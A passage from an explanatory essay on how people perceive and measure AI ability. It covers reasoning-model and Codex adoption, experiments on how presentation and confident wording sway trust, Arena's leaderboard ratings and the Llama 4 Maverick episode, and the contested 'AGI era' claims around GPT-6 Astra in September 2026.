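| OpenAI staff | Codex | Per week, mid-2026 | Almost all |

Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) uses Altman's figures to explain why OpenAI expected so much more enthusiasm for GPT-5 than it got. It says OpenAI's staff had been judging their models at full strength, while most customers had never chosen the stronger ones. This is plausible, but the figures are daily, so they don't show how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. If 7% of a group who use ChatGPT every day get a reasoning model on any given day, the share who see one within 30 days is 7% if they are always the same people, but 89% if a new 7% is picked at random each day.

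The share of free users using a reasoning model grew at least sevenfold within days of the launch, probably because the router now selected one for them. Altman's figures do not separate the router's choices from the users' own, and curiosity about a new product may have contributed. Even so, the increase suggests that many people had gone without a stronger model because they had not picked it from a menu.

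Codex is a bigger step up from chat, and fewer people use it. On personal accounts, under 1% of users tried it, but it produced 16.5% of the combined output tokens from ChatGPT and Codex. The average Codex user therefore got at least about 20 times as much output from Codex as the average ChatGPT user did from ChatGPT. Codex's share of output was 63.3% on business accounts and 99.8% among OpenAI's staff.

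Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. Access to files, colleagues' habits and the kind of work must also matter. OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, since they have no usage limits and know the models well. All the researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. Their data leave out rival agents such as Claude Code, so the share of people who use some coding agent is higher than the table shows.

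The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold. An automated classifier estimated those times, and Codex did not necessarily complete the tasks. The distinction between ChatGPT and Codex is also becoming less clear, since ChatGPT used an outside tool in 21.9% of its turns, compared with 60.3% for Codex.

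### Easy questions and long tasks

Giving everyone the strongest model might not change their opinion of it. If a company put a general intelligence behind the familiar text box, people would still ask it for recipes, polite emails and explanations of their electricity bills. Current models already handle most such requests well, which leaves little room for visible improvement. Everyday conversation then works like a saturated benchmark, and an advanced model and a general intelligence might look the same to most users.

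An invented example shows how large the problem is. Model A answers 95% of a user's questions correctly and model B answers 99%, so A makes five times as many mistakes. If the user asks each model ten questions, there is a 54% chance of seeing no mistake from either. To detect the difference reliably, a tester needs many more. The usual approximation for the number of questions per model is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

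where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference between two equally good models to 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). With 0.95 and 0.99, the formula gives about 280 questions for each model. The tester would also have to know the right answer to every one, while an ordinary user often asks because they don't know.

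Telling the two models apart takes far fewer questions when the questions are harder. If A succeeds on 10% of them and B on 50%, about 20 questions per model are enough, and a user can type those into a text box too. The choice of questions therefore hides the difference between the models more than the text box does.

Long tasks can separate the models even when each step is easy. The same two invented models now attempt a job with 100 steps, in which a single failed step spoils the result. If the steps succeed independently at the original rates, A finishes with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and B with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. About 20 jobs per model would reveal the difference. Twenty jobs contain 2,000 steps, so the models do more work than in the test with 280 questions, but the tester has far fewer results to check. Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes. The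 gap will be wider than calculated if B is better at this as well, but narrower if both models recover from most mistakes.

Such jobs are tedious in a chat window, but agents carry out the steps themselves, which makes the differences easier to see. *The twilight of the chatbots* (Mollick, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and built a software package that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. A model that gave up after an hour would look very different from Opus on that job, even if both wrote equally good emails. Mollick also asked several models to build an interactive simulation of a harbour changing over time, and found that they differed greatly in design and judgement. Epoch's work tests also separated two models that roughly tied on its benchmark index.

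A person needs a long task to hand over and enough knowledge to judge the result to notice such differences. Mollick describes a separate study of Claude Code users in which software engineers were about as successful at coding tasks as people from other professions. Experience in the subject of the task mattered more than profession, and people who had it also got more useful output from each prompt.

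## When only the presentation changes

OpenAI changed the model and the interface together when it launched ChatGPT, so the launch can't show how much people's opinion of a system depends on presentation alone. Experimenters can test this by keeping the system or the content of its answers the same and changing the system's description or the length or tone of the answers.

People can misjudge an AI system by believing a false answer, expecting the system to do things it cannot do, or crediting it with thoughts and feelings it does not have. They can make one of these mistakes without making the others. For example, someone who regards a chatbot as a mere machine may still accept every answer it gives, as most people do with a calculator.

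### Machines, tools and companions

Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested the effect of showing people one of three videos. These researchers are not the Chen and colleagues of the *Nature* commentary. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and one presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group saw no video.

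In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of computing rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The group shown the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for the others. Its ratings were about half a point higher for both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but no higher for physiological ones. Even in this group, the emotional ratings were near the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. They may still have guessed what the researchers expected.

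Viewers of the companion video attributed the most mind to language models, but they trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did, rating their trust at 4.31 compared with 4.77.

Nine months later, Allison Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found the same effect on beliefs. This time they also measured reliance. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions, each with a reply from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

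Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% after no video, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The companion video changed what people believed about the models' minds, but there was no sign that it changed how much they relied on the models. Whichever video they saw, people judged correctness poorly, agreeing with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They were better at noticing contradictions, as agreement fell from 85% for consistent replies to 62% for self-contradictory ones. Viewers of the machine video agreed with self-contradictory replies 57% of the time, and seem to have read a little more critically.

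Trying the system also weakened the video's effect. Companion viewers who had already used Theta's replies gave language models a lower score for cognitive capacities (5.41) than those who had not (5.83). The experiment measured only the immediate effect of one video on a quiz with nothing at stake, and Theta contradicted itself far more often than a commercial chatbot probably would. Years of advertising could have a larger effect, or everyday use could cancel it.

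### Telling users what a chatbot is like

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot. They told some that it had no motives, some that it cared about its users and some that it would try to manipulate them. About half of the participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA. The study's supplement gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

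| Chatbot and rating | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3: effective at giving advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| GPT-3: seemed human | 3.22 | 3.31 | 3.98 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| ELIZA: effective at giving advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

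For GPT-3, the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in how human it seemed is not. For ELIZA, none of the 12 ratings of the chatbot differed significantly between the groups. A kind description could improve people's opinion of a fairly good chatbot, but it had no significant effect on their opinion of a bad one.

The advice rating measures perceived ability, while the empathy rating is closer to a judgement about a mind. Nobody checked whether the advice was good, so the ratings show that the description affected people's opinions, but not which group was more accurate.

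People also did not believe everything the researchers told them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the "caring" group and 79% of the "no motives" group believed the description they were given, but only 44% of the "manipulative" group did. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) puts the last figure at 24%, which fits the supplement better. The supplement's averages imply that about 99 people were told the chatbot was manipulative and about 33 people in the whole study concluded that it was, so at most about a third of the "manipulative" group believed the description.

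Unlike Theta's prepared replies, the GPT-3 chatbot's answers depended on what people typed. Someone who expected manipulation might write more suspiciously and get colder replies, which would seem to confirm the suspicion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this a feedback loop, and they looked for it by using software to score the emotional tone of every message. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more negative over time. The evidence is weaker for those who thought it caring. The chatbot's tone became significantly more positive on only one of two scoring methods, and the users' own tone showed no significant rise on either. ELIZA's tone showed no significant trend in any group.

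The changes were small. Over a conversation of average length, the tone of the replies to suspicious users fell by about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The analysis also grouped people by what they concluded about the chatbot rather than by what the researchers had told them, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the suspicion instead of the other way round. But if the loop is real, people with different expectations got different conversations, and part of the difference in their ratings correctly reflected that. Researchers could find out how large that part is by showing the transcripts to graders who have not heard any of the descriptions.

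### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to difficult multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users of a chat window do not normally see these probabilities.

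One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The explanations therefore gave readers much less information about which answers were doubtful than was available inside the models.

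In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. A confident version might begin "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and a doubtful one "I am not sure". The shortest versions were a single sentence of this kind, about nine words long. The median length of the long explanations ranged from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

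More confident wording strongly raised people's estimates, and so did longer explanations, even at the same level of expressed confidence. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

The explanations differed in content as well as presentation, because an instruction to sound unsure can make a model invent reasons for doubt. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but its doubtful explanation suggested that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Longer explanations also contain more material that could in principle help a careful reader, but in this experiment they made readers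 more confident without improving their judgement.

A company could also reduce people's mistakes by changing how answers are presented, without improving the answers themselves. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an interface that matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements people had made when wording and confidence happened to agree. People's estimates then came closer to the answers' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

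The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Experts using a more accurate model might be harder to mislead, but people who use a model for subjects they know little about are in much the same position as the participants.

### One answer or ten

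A language model may give a different answer each time someone asks the same question, but a chat window normally shows only one. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, tested whether showing ten answers would make people trust a model less readily and think of it less as a person. Nineteen people, almost all graduate students, saw GPT-4's answers to a question in three forms: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with the similarities highlighted in colour. They then filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed.

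The overall analysis found no significant effect on any of the questionnaires. This is weak evidence that there is no effect. With 19 people who each see every version, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if the change is at least

$$\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{19}}\approx 0.64$$

standard deviations. The experiment would probably have missed a more modest effect. The participants also scored low on a test of the tendency to see human traits in objects, which left less room for a reduction.

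The interviews suggest another reason the averages barely moved: people drew opposite conclusions from the same display. One participant decided from conflicting answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the varied answers showed how much the model knew, and a third found the variation lifelike because a person asked ten times would not repeat the same words.

Agreement between answers can also mislead. One puzzle describes three unrelated women. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother, and Olive has a sister. The puzzle asks who has an elder brother, and the answer must be Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print for it begin by naming Keira, so a reader who went by the majority would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

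### Voice, delay and visible reasoning

Other interface features should be tested with the same kind of experiment. Swoopes and colleagues cite research from as early as 1993 in which a voice encouraged people to see human traits in computers, and Allison Chen and colleagues cite similar findings for politeness and a human-like appearance. These findings concern whether a system seems like a person, and do not show that people misjudge whether its answers are right.

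The effect of first-person language is hard to separate from the effect of the message. Steyvers and colleagues used phrases such as "I am not sure" throughout, so their results show the effect of expressed doubt, not of the word "I". An experimenter could isolate the effect of "I" by comparing "I am not sure that the answer is A" with "The answer may not be A".

Delay and visible reasoning can carry information. If a model does better when it reasons for longer, a user may be right to trust a slower answer more. The artificial delay in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests gave no such information. An experimenter could show everyone the same finished answers, some after an artificial wait or with the model's reasoning shown, and measure whether readers get better at picking out the wrong answers or only become more confident. The results for long explanations suggest the latter. But people did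 notice Theta's contradictions, so visible reasoning might help when it contains an obvious mistake.

### Voting between two anonymous answers

Millions of people have compared AI answers on Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names removes the influence of the brand, but the voter still sees each answer's length, layout and tone.

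Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who have not all played one another. Each model $i$ gets a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and B beats model C in 60%. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and so are B's against C. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means that A should win 69% of the time even if the two have never met. On the scale used for chess ratings, odds of 1.5 are worth

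$$400\log_{10}1.5\approx 70$$

points, so A is about 70 points above B and 141 above C.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results. The ratings are also relative, since adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions. The ranking includes no human competitor, so first place shows that voters preferred a model to its rivals but doesn't measure how close it is to human ability.

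Voters also do not have to check the answers, so they may choose a wrong one because it looks thorough and they assume it is correct. If enough voters do this, readers of the leaderboard will misjudge the model's ability.

### Adding style to the calculation

In 2024 the research group that then ran the site tried to measure how much style affected the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of each answer to the calculation: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For a feature $f$, the comparison starts from

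$$\frac{f_i-f_j}{f_i+f_j}$$

which measures the difference in proportion to the total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the four features so that their effects are comparable. If $z_s$ is the rescaled difference for feature $s$, the new formula is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\beta_i-\beta_j+\sum_s\gamma_s z_s\right)}}$$

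The calculation estimates each $\gamma_s$, the effect of a style feature, together with the models' strengths. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When length was left out, the estimate for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

Suppose two models are equally strong, but one gives answers that are one unit longer on the rescaled measure (one standard deviation, if the rescaling is the usual kind). The value of 0.249 means that the model with longer answers has odds of winning of $e^{0.249}=1.28$, so it wins 56% of votes. The ordinary calculation would put it 43 points ahead, but the new one adjusts for length and rates the two models equally.

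Some rankings changed considerably.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Style control can also remove too much. As LMSYS acknowledges, an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. The calculation cannot separate the effect of the extra words from that of the better reasoning. Adding more features does not solve this. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also counts emoji and measures how positive an answer sounds, but LMArena notes that this analysis is still observational, since cheerful answers might be better for other reasons. A stronger method would be to lay out the same answer in two ways and show voters one layout at random.

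### Clarity as part of quality

A defender of the ordinary ranking can argue that style control measures the wrong thing. When someone votes for the answer that helped them more, how it explains things is part of the help. If two models find the same fault in the shop owner's script, an answer that sets out the repair in numbered steps is more useful than one that leaves it in a dense paragraph. Explaining well is also a human ability that a general intelligence should have. LMSYS itself wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

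This is a good reason to keep the ordinary ranking for choosing an assistant, but it doesn't justify rewarding length, because longer answers are often less clear. In the valuation study, ChatGPT often raised subtasks nobody had asked about, and this was associated with worse work. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

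If a layout makes an answer clearer, it should help readers do something better, such as repair a script or notice a mistake. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same facts in different forms and then setting them a task. A vote taken just after reading cannot show whether readers understood the answer or only felt that they did.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 one model name appeared to hold two very different positions on the leaderboard. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on the 5th. Its announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported this as Maverick's position, then added a correction because he had missed that the tested version was not the one Meta had released.

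Three days later LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to test the released version. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

Ranks can exaggerate differences, including the fall from second to 32nd. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between scores were often marginal, and on the chess scale a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* records that the released model ranked 15th of 101 at the time on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but 15th place suggests a respectable model that was not among the very best.

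Meta had customised the model itself, so more than the presentation changed. The experimental version may have given better answers as well as more appealing ones, and the two ranks can't show how much each contributed. The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test is a cleaner example, since only the instructions changed. The Maverick episode does show that a score applies to the exact version tested. Someone who downloaded Maverick because of its second place got a different model from the one people had voted for.

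### Private tests and lucky scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how companies privately tested unreleased models on the Arena and could publish only some of the scores. It also argues that makers of proprietary models got more of the site's data than makers of open ones, which helped them tune their models to its voters' preferences. Arena replied that it stood by the platform's integrity, and that it showed the best models more often regardless of who made them.

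Selective publication can raise a score through luck alone. In one ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* published with its open-source code, the experimental Maverick scored 1067, give or take about 8 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 4 points. A company that tested ten equally good variants with errors of that size and published only the best score would gain about 1.54 × 4, or 6 points, on average. The gap between the experimental Maverick and the next model in the list was also 6 points. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best one is a real improvement.

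Arena's present rules deal with part of this. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Companies may still test several variants privately, but when they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A variant that was lucky the first time will probably not be so lucky again, so the new votes correct for luck, but they do not correct for a model having learned to please Arena's voters.

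The rules on instructions have also changed. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the company choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The later version omits the sentence allowing this. A persona affected the results of the Turing test, so readers of a leaderboard have good reason to ask what instructions each model received.

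### How Arena ranks models now

Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry model and publishes style-controlled ratings for text. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to ratings without style control for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. Arena also shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst positions that the uncertainty in the scores allows, to discourage people from reading too much into small gaps.

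In 2026 Arena found two more influences on the votes. It had begun to turn some ordinary conversations into contests partway through, and in these contests voters favoured the answer on the left. This is clearly an effect of presentation, since an answer's position does not change its wording. Models also did better if the earlier part of the conversation came from a model made by the same company. Voters may like a consistent style, or a model may be better at continuing text that resembles its own. Arena now corrects for both by adding terms to the calculation, as it does for length.

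According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena began supplementing human votes with AutoEvals in July 2026. These rank models using software trained on millions of users' preferences. This makes testing faster, but the software may learn voters' bias towards long answers along with their good judgement.

In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents based on what happens during a job, including how often users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. Its first "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena revised the score in September. Records of behaviour are harder to influence with headings and bold text than votes are, but they still depend partly on appearance, because a user may download an attractive file without noticing that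 its figures are wrong.

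## September 2026: the announcement of an "AGI era"

Arena hides the names of models so that voters judge only the answers. By contrast, the best-known claims that AGI had arrived came from two famous executives, the president of the company that built the model and the head of the company that supplied its chips.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks and Brockman's closing words, "Welcome to the AGI era." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds a prediction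 about when people would later say AGI was created: "I think it might be about this model."

Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

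On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Huang was replying to its head, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The same day, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution, arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

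Huang had also said in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had been achieved, and the standard there was an AI that could create a $1 billion company. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts his claim with research papers that reached the opposite conclusion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the September post did not mention the $1 billion standard. There was little sign that AI had met it. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (虎嗅网, 2026), on a Chinese business site, describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its losses are evidence about earlier models.

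AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web, however, attributes a definition to Brockman, "systems generally smarter than humans", but this includes no test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the definition refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools.

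### Astra and the stronger internal model

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. These include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, taking a university course and doing the jobs people are paid to do. In the Lovelace test, a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. The society found no generally accepted test of AGI.

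The society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on its instructions, so a pass by one OpenAI model is only weak evidence that another would pass. The coffee test raises a different problem because it requires a robot as well as a model.

Astra's own results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office procedures. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) infers that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails when procedures are long and goals unclear. This fits the results of Epoch's work tests, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish it, since the tests also differ in difficulty.

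The size of the advance depended on the measure. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, even when both used the same harness. But on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, both models scored 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof. Astra then translated it into a form a computer could check. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's best system can do in mathematics, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

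Outsiders could test Astra but not the internal model. A laboratory can choose which of an internal model's successes to publish, and nobody outside can count its failures or try it on office work. The internal model is relevant to the claim that AGI exists somewhere, but the claim that Astra is AGI needs evidence from Astra.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. He had drawn it up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet in December 2024. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They describe the first four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, the next two for experts and the last four for the most proficient humans.

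| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language |
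| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance.

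The bet's rules forbid combining ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a product that does it. An internal model could therefore help Brundage win the bet without supporting the claim about Astra.

Only six tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so an AI must also do at least two of the four hardest to win, and one as capable as most professionals could fail. Roytburg says the list illustrates what a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Eight successes would be good evidence of general intelligence, but an AI that managed only seven might still have it.

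On launch day, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his remark. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in few moves, but the bet covers almost any video game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the last task, but one proof does not meet the standard suggested in the bet's clarified rules, which is to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures.

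### Specialists for and against

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. One such failure would refute a claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but not the weaker claim in the February *Nature* article, which requires matching almost all of them.

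Marcus's first reaction was more favourable than his reply to Huang. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model impressive and welcomed its use of compact symbolic descriptions of the ARC games, a method he had long recommended. He wanted to know how robust this ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Epoch's work tests partly support this expectation.

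Other objections concern how the models learn. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing what Goertzel can do would be a considerable achievement for a machine, so his objection depends mostly on the lack of a creative spark, which is harder to test.

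The economist Basil Halperin said that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because Halperin was not using Astra, his example does not show what Astra can do.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google and co-author of the earlier Noema essay, thinks that AGI arrived well before Astra, with the first large language models. He treats generality and strength as separate scales, as DeepMind's Levels of AGI does, and considers early language models general but weak. He argues that predicting text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model trained on that one task acquires an open-ended range of abilities. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such clean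 separation in language models. This is a good argument that the models are general in one sense, but it does not show that they are as capable as people, which most definitions of AGI also require.

The consultancy Forrester took a middle position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which applies criteria the firm published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester gives Astra a clear pass on tools and a bare pass on learning, and calls collaboration "the thin leg". The pass on tools rests on Astra writing its own code during the ARC games, which ARC Prize observed in a harness that let Astra run programs. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but its first stage of AGI requires a system to work only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an unusual meaning of "general".

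### The Microsoft clause

For several years, OpenAI's agreements gave Microsoft, its main backer, rights to technology developed before AGI but not to AGI itself, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing the declaration. This conflict had little practical effect while AI was clearly far from the human level. As systems approached the level at which people disagreed about whether they counted as AGI, the two companies had financial reasons to interpret the same evidence differently.

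According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, an online summary of Kahn's article, the contract defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits once a company has earned them, but profits do not measure intelligence. A narrow system that designed one very successful drug might reach the threshold, while a general system that OpenAI gave away might never reach it.

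In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. This gave the panel the final decision, but its members would still need a definition of AGI, which the announcement did not provide. The new terms also reduced the consequences of a declaration, since Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came before then.

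By the time of Astra's launch, AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, and 虎嗅网 reports that a fixed term had replaced it. A date has nothing to do with intelligence either, but it works for the contract because both companies can tell when it has passed. The change also meant that Brockman's welcome to the AGI era in September 2026 did not raise the question of whether OpenAI was making a declaration for the panel to examine, as it would have under the October 2025 terms.

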